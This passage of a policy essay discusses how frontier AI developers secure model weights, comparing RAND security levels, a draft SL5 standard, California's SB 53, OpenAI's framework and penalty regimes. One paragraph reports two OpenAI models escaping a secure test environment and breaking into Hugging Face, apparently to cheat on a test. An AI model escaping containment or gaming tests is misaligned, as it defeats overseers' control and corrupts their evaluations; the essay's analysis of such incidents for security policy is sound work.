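Developers don't publish their security levels, as the speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, pointed out. An older piece, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimated that most were at SL2 or SL3 and suggested that SL5 could take five years of research. In 2025, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a personal essay by a member of the safety group Apollo Research, judged that the leading companies were at least several years from even a reduced version of SL5. These are informed guesses by outsiders, and the companies' own security staff might rate them differently.

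Developers have also aimed lower than SL5. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights from states, and that Google DeepMind planned only up to SL4. Anthropic has since replaced the policy behind that comparison with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Some of the industry is now preparing for SL5. In March 2026, a nonprofit task force that consulted security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI published a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes the attacker as roughly 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

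The draft also explains why a company can't reach this level of security just by spending money. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and chip makers need years to add them. Private employers may be unable to vet staff well enough without the government's help. The draft would keep the weights in a single building and physically limit how fast data could leave it, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

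Meanwhile, attacks are becoming easier. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped a secure test environment and exploited a software flaw, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. Weeks later, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Neither event shows what an attack costs, but both suggest that a model can now do work that used to require scarce and expensive experts.

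This matters for RAND's levels because they reflect what each kind of attacker could do in 2024. RAND expected states to have large numbers of unpublished software flaws, which is one reason SL4 is so much stricter than SL3. A criminal group that can find such flaws with AI has gained part of a state's advantage, so SL3 may no longer stop it. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, but that won't help much against bribery or careless handling of access. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but a thief could also start with a contractor's access.

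### The assessment: one framework under the Order Express test

A written assessment carries over well, with one change. The clinic in the earlier example had to estimate its yearly chance of a breach, and insurance claims offer some guide to that figure. Nobody has a comparable record of weight thefts, so a developer can more usefully name the attackers it might face and judge whether its safeguards would stop each one, which is how RAND's levels work.

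DFS applied a similar two-part test to Order Express. It asked whether the firm had considered threats specific to its business in the assessment, and whether it had evaluated its existing safeguards. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) takes the first part to mean that an assessment must reflect a firm's own systems, vendors and data.

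OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under California's SB 53. Its security section is about two pages long. The table applies both parts of the DFS test to it.

| What the framework covers | Does it name a threat specific to OpenAI? | Does it judge the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| **Unreleased weights:** encryption, monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, logs | No | No |
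| **Tools that give access to weights:** authorized staff only, limits on speed, monitoring | No | It promises regular reviews of access but gives no findings |
| **Insiders:** screening, training, monitoring, and isolated environments for running models | It names insiders, in terms that would fit any company | No |
| **Testing:** staged attacks, scans, outside audits | No | It says that tests validate the safeguards but gives no results |

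As a risk assessment, the published text would fail both parts. The safeguards look sensible, and several appear at RAND's SL3. But the section doesn't name any outside attacker, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI intends to stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or both.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the second part matters. OpenAI says in its framework that it runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. Two months later, two models escaped from one of these environments. The incident didn't involve a theft of weights, and no assessment can foresee every failure, but a reader of the framework couldn't tell how well OpenAI had tested that safeguard or what the tests had found.

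This result doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law or has a poor assessment in its files. SB 53 requires a description of the company's approach, and the section probably provides one. OpenAI also calls the document a public summary of the framework it prepared under the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires a security goal that names the kinds of attackers the company intends to stop, so the full version should contain some of what is missing here. Californians have only the summary, not the full document that DFS could read in Order Express's case.

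Other companies have published more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that listed the attackers it covered, including terrorist organizations, corporate spies and state programs that don't single out a target. That list comes closer to passing the first part of the test, though any leading developer could have written it.

To pass both parts, a developer would have to write something like this invented passage: "Sixty engineers can start jobs on the servers that hold the weights. The most serious threat is that a foreign intelligence service recruits one of them. A second person has to approve each job but might miss a malicious one that looked routine. In the latest test, outside experts using one engineer's login copied 4% of a decoy file before an alarm went off."

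The company could safely publish the second sentence, but the other three would be useful to a spy. They would also be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, for the same reasons that breach lawyers are wary of written reports. A company is more likely to write an assessment this candid if the law lets it give the assessment to a regulator in confidence.

### Safeguards: a minimum that stops short of SL5

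Coglianese and Lazer's case for letting firms write their own rules is strongest where the firms differ widely and their technology keeps changing. AI developers' technology keeps changing, but the developers don't differ widely, since they store similar files on similar chips. RAND observes that standards for a narrow type of system can be more concrete than general ones. A regulator could therefore require more specific safeguards of AI developers than the FTC can of lenders and tax preparers.

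None of the three state laws does so. The Illinois act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and leaves the choice of safeguards to them. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* overstates the act by describing it as requiring developers to adopt safeguards against theft and tampering from January 2027.

The best candidates for a legal minimum are measures that most experts accept and an inspector can verify, such as keeping a list of every copy of the weights and requiring at least two people to approve access. A limit on how fast data can leave the servers is also easy to check, but RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether it works and how much it disrupts ordinary use. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought that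 was unnecessary or impractical.

Nobody can reach SL5 yet, so a law requiring it now would be impossible to follow. It would also slow research, including research on safety. According to the essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, safety researchers are likely to suffer especially, because much of their work requires broad access to the newest models. Some measures would also never pay for themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, argues that developers face state threats beyond what one company can handle. It recommends that governments share classified intelligence and help pay for protections that companies can't justify commercially. The older rules have no equivalent. HIPAA, for example, doesn't offer hospitals money for encryption.

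A law could meanwhile require each developer to tell a regulator which attackers it can and can't stop today, and what it would need to stop the next group. That would at least give the government a list of what it has to provide.

### Signatures and inspections

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers certify every year that they follow their frameworks, with penalties for material misrepresentation. For model weights, this certification would be only as useful as the framework, because an executive can always certify compliance with a vague requirement such as "appropriate access controls". New York's insurers have a harder task because they certify compliance with sections that DFS wrote. A certification for AI developers would need similar sections, and an equivalent of New York's acknowledgment of noncompliance so that a company with a known gap could report it honestly.

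Inspections carry over better than any other part of the older rules, because a regulator could visit every large developer each year. While on the company's premises, inspectors could read the full security plan, compare it with access logs and interview staff.

Regulators could also test developers' security directly. RAND's SL4 includes attempts by the company's own testers to steal the weights. A regulator could hire a team to try to steal a decoy file as large as the real one, and record how much the team copied before anyone noticed. Regulators could do this for a dozen developers. They mostly judge health organizations by their documents because they can't stage a comparable theft at all 1.8 million of them.

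Such a test can expose weak security more easily than it can prove strong security. A team that fails to steal the decoy in six weeks hasn't shown that 1,000 experts would fail in three years. Gekker and colleagues also say the field still has to develop specifications for top-level attack tests and protocols for auditing AI companies. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and audits, and would benefit if governments required them. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

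A draft of the Great American AI Act would have required the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal programs, to audit the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic's proposal would have developers test their own defenses, tell an agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them, and eventually try tests run by or with the government.

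### Penalties after a theft

The penalties in the older rules depend on someone discovering a breach, and a breach involving model weights may go undiscovered. When a state does find a violation, the fine will be small for the companies involved. The table compares Order Express's settlement with the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 and with the EU's limit. The company with $20 billion in revenue is hypothetical.

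| Case | Yearly revenue | Penalty | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order Express, actual settlement** | Under $7.5 million | $250,000 | More than 3.3% |
| **SB 53, smallest large developer** | $500 million | Up to $1 million | 0.2% |
| **SB 53, very large developer** | $20 billion | Up to $1 million | 0.005% |
| **EU AI Act, very large developer** | $20 billion | Up to $600 million | 3% |

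To match the share of revenue that Order Express paid, the fine would have to be about $16.7 million for the smallest large developer and $667 million for the one with $20 billion in revenue, which takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. DFS charged Order Express with three violations, so a fairer comparison might use three violations of SB 53, but even $3 million is 0.6% of the smaller developer's revenue. The EU's limit is close to the share that Order Express, a small money transmitter, paid in New York.

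Larger fines would help, but they wouldn't be enough. The developer in the first example loses $150 million a year on the stricter isolation, even after counting the thefts it avoids. A fine would have to reach $3 billion per theft to make the upgrade worthwhile, because the upgrade prevents only one theft every 20 years on average. If half of all thefts stayed secret, the fine would have to be $6 billion. No legislature has proposed a fine anywhere near that size for a single theft, and a company might not survive it. Penalties for skipping a required safeguard are more practical, because an inspector can find the gap before anyone steals the weights.

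### Are published plans enough for now?

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (lead author Scott Singer), defends California's SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose them. Government then checks their claims and uses what it learns to write better rules.

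Anthropic took a similar view in December 2025, when it published its framework for SB 53. The company wanted flexible, lightweight requirements that didn't prescribe technical methods, and an explicit ban on lying about compliance. It argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew.

The advocacy group ARI objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and no minimum standard. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI wrote its critique to oppose using SB 53 as the model for a federal law, which would be much harder to amend than a state one.

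Anthropic and OpenAI have both since asked for stricter requirements. By June 2026 Anthropic was saying that transparency alone was not enough. It proposed requiring developers to maintain a security program covering weights, training systems and outside partners, publish a general description of it, and give an agency full details on request. Penalties under the proposal would rise with global revenue. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development and to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

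Companies can gain from rules that burden their rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, though he said the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI says its own improvements have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The revenue threshold in SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because a company with revenue just over $500 million would face much the same security costs as one 40 times its size.

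The case for waiting is weaker for weights than for other AI risks. Outsiders can test a released model and compare the results with its developer's published claims, but publication produces little evidence about weight security. The frameworks leave out the details, thefts may stay hidden, and the state laws don't require a report of a theft unless someone gets hurt. California could wait several years under these rules and gain little evidence about which safeguards work. Confidential filing and yearly inspections would produce that evidence without prescribing any technical method, so even people who worry about premature rules have reason to support them.
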